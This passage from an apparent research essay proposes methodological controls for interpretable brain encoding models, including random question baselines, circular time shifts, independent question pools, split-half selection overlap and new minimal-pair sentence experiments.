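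This isn't quite the control Nastase wants, because each voxel got its own selection of features. The selections drew on 828 different sparse features across the language areas, while Singh and colleagues use the same 35 questions everywhere. The stimuli were also 200 separate sentences instead of hours of stories. These features predicted better than Benara and colleagues' questions, but that doesn't show whether readable questions are at a disadvantage when the numbers are equal. The lasso had only 29 questions to choose from, compared with thousands of language-model features, and Benara and colleagues had selected those questions for stories.

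### Checks a researcher can run

The easiest check is to compare the chosen questions with random ones. Drawing many random sets of 35 from the same pool of 606 shows how much the selection contributed, while using questions about random words shows how much any set of that size can predict. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) does something similar with images, drawing control concepts from a large pool of random phrases unrelated to the dataset. For text, the questions about random words should be answered yes about as often as the real ones. Otherwise, their columns will be nearly all zeros, and they will predict worse for that reason alone.

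A related control keeps the questions but breaks their connection with the brain data. Lepori and colleagues tried to predict responses to sentences from the features of the wrong sentences, and all their real feature sets did better than this. In stories, both the answers and the brain responses change slowly, so shuffling individual time points would remove the slow changes and make the control too easy to beat. For story data, Lepori and colleagues instead used a circular shift, which slides the whole series along in time and moves the end to the beginning. This keeps the slow changes, but the answers no longer match what the person was hearing.

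Next, someone else should write a second pool without seeing the first, and the researchers should repeat the whole selection. Yan and colleagues did something similar when they replaced descriptions written for bird species with descriptions written for the categories in ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. With lists of 32 descriptions, accuracy was 60.4% for the ImageNet pool and 60.3% for the bird pool. Because the two different pools produced lists that were about equally accurate, accuracy doesn't show that either list is the right one. The source of the pool does sometimes affect accuracy slightly. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a general list of predefined concepts beat concepts written by a language model by two to three percentage points on four image models.

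The second pool should come from a different person or a different language model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generates five concept lists with the same model and compares them in pairs. This shows how much the lists vary from run to run, but it would not reveal patterns that recur in every run. Comparing the answers to questions is also better than comparing their wording. If a regression on the second set's answers can predict the answers to each question in the first set, the two sets contain much the same information, even if no question appears in both. The maps may still look different, as in the example of indoor and outdoor places.

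Researchers can also repeat the selection on separate halves of the stories and count how many questions appear in both lists. Two random sets of 35 questions from a pool of 606 would share about two (35²/606), so an overlap of 20 would be far more than chance would produce. Stability selection and BC-LLM already produce many selections, which makes this comparison easy. The count should treat near-duplicates as one question, because otherwise two wordings of a question about place would be counted as a disagreement.

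Lepori and colleagues ran this check on their sparse features by splitting the 200 sentences in half and repeating the selection on each half. For each half, they listed the 15 features selected most often for the voxels that respond to abstract or concrete meaning, and the two lists shared 11 features. The overlap was much smaller for individual voxels. Features selected in both halves made up only 24% of all those selected in either half for abstract voxels, and 19% for concrete voxels. This is far more than chance would produce with 32,000 features, but it means that most of a single voxel's list depends on which sentences the person heard. We can therefore trust claims about which features matter to a whole group of voxels much more than claims about one voxel.

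The most informative check is also the most expensive, because it needs new recordings. Researchers would write pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as "She met him in Lisbon" and "She met him in secret", instead of paragraphs that emphasise a subject. They would first run the answerer on both sentences to confirm that only the answer to the question about places changes. The model then predicts that a voxel's responses to the two sentences will differ by that question's weight. If the weight actually comes from a missing question about people, this difference should not appear, because both sentences mention the same people.

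Varying two properties together can provide evidence about which questions fit best. Suppose a voxel's response is 1 to a sentence that mentions only a place or only a time, and 0 to a sentence that mentions neither. A model with separate questions about place and time predicts 2 for a sentence that mentions both. If the measured response is 1, the single question "Does the text say where or when something happens?" describes the voxel better than the two separate questions. If it is 2, the separate questions fit, but so do their sum and difference, and testing more combinations of places and times won't show which pair is right as long as the responses add up.
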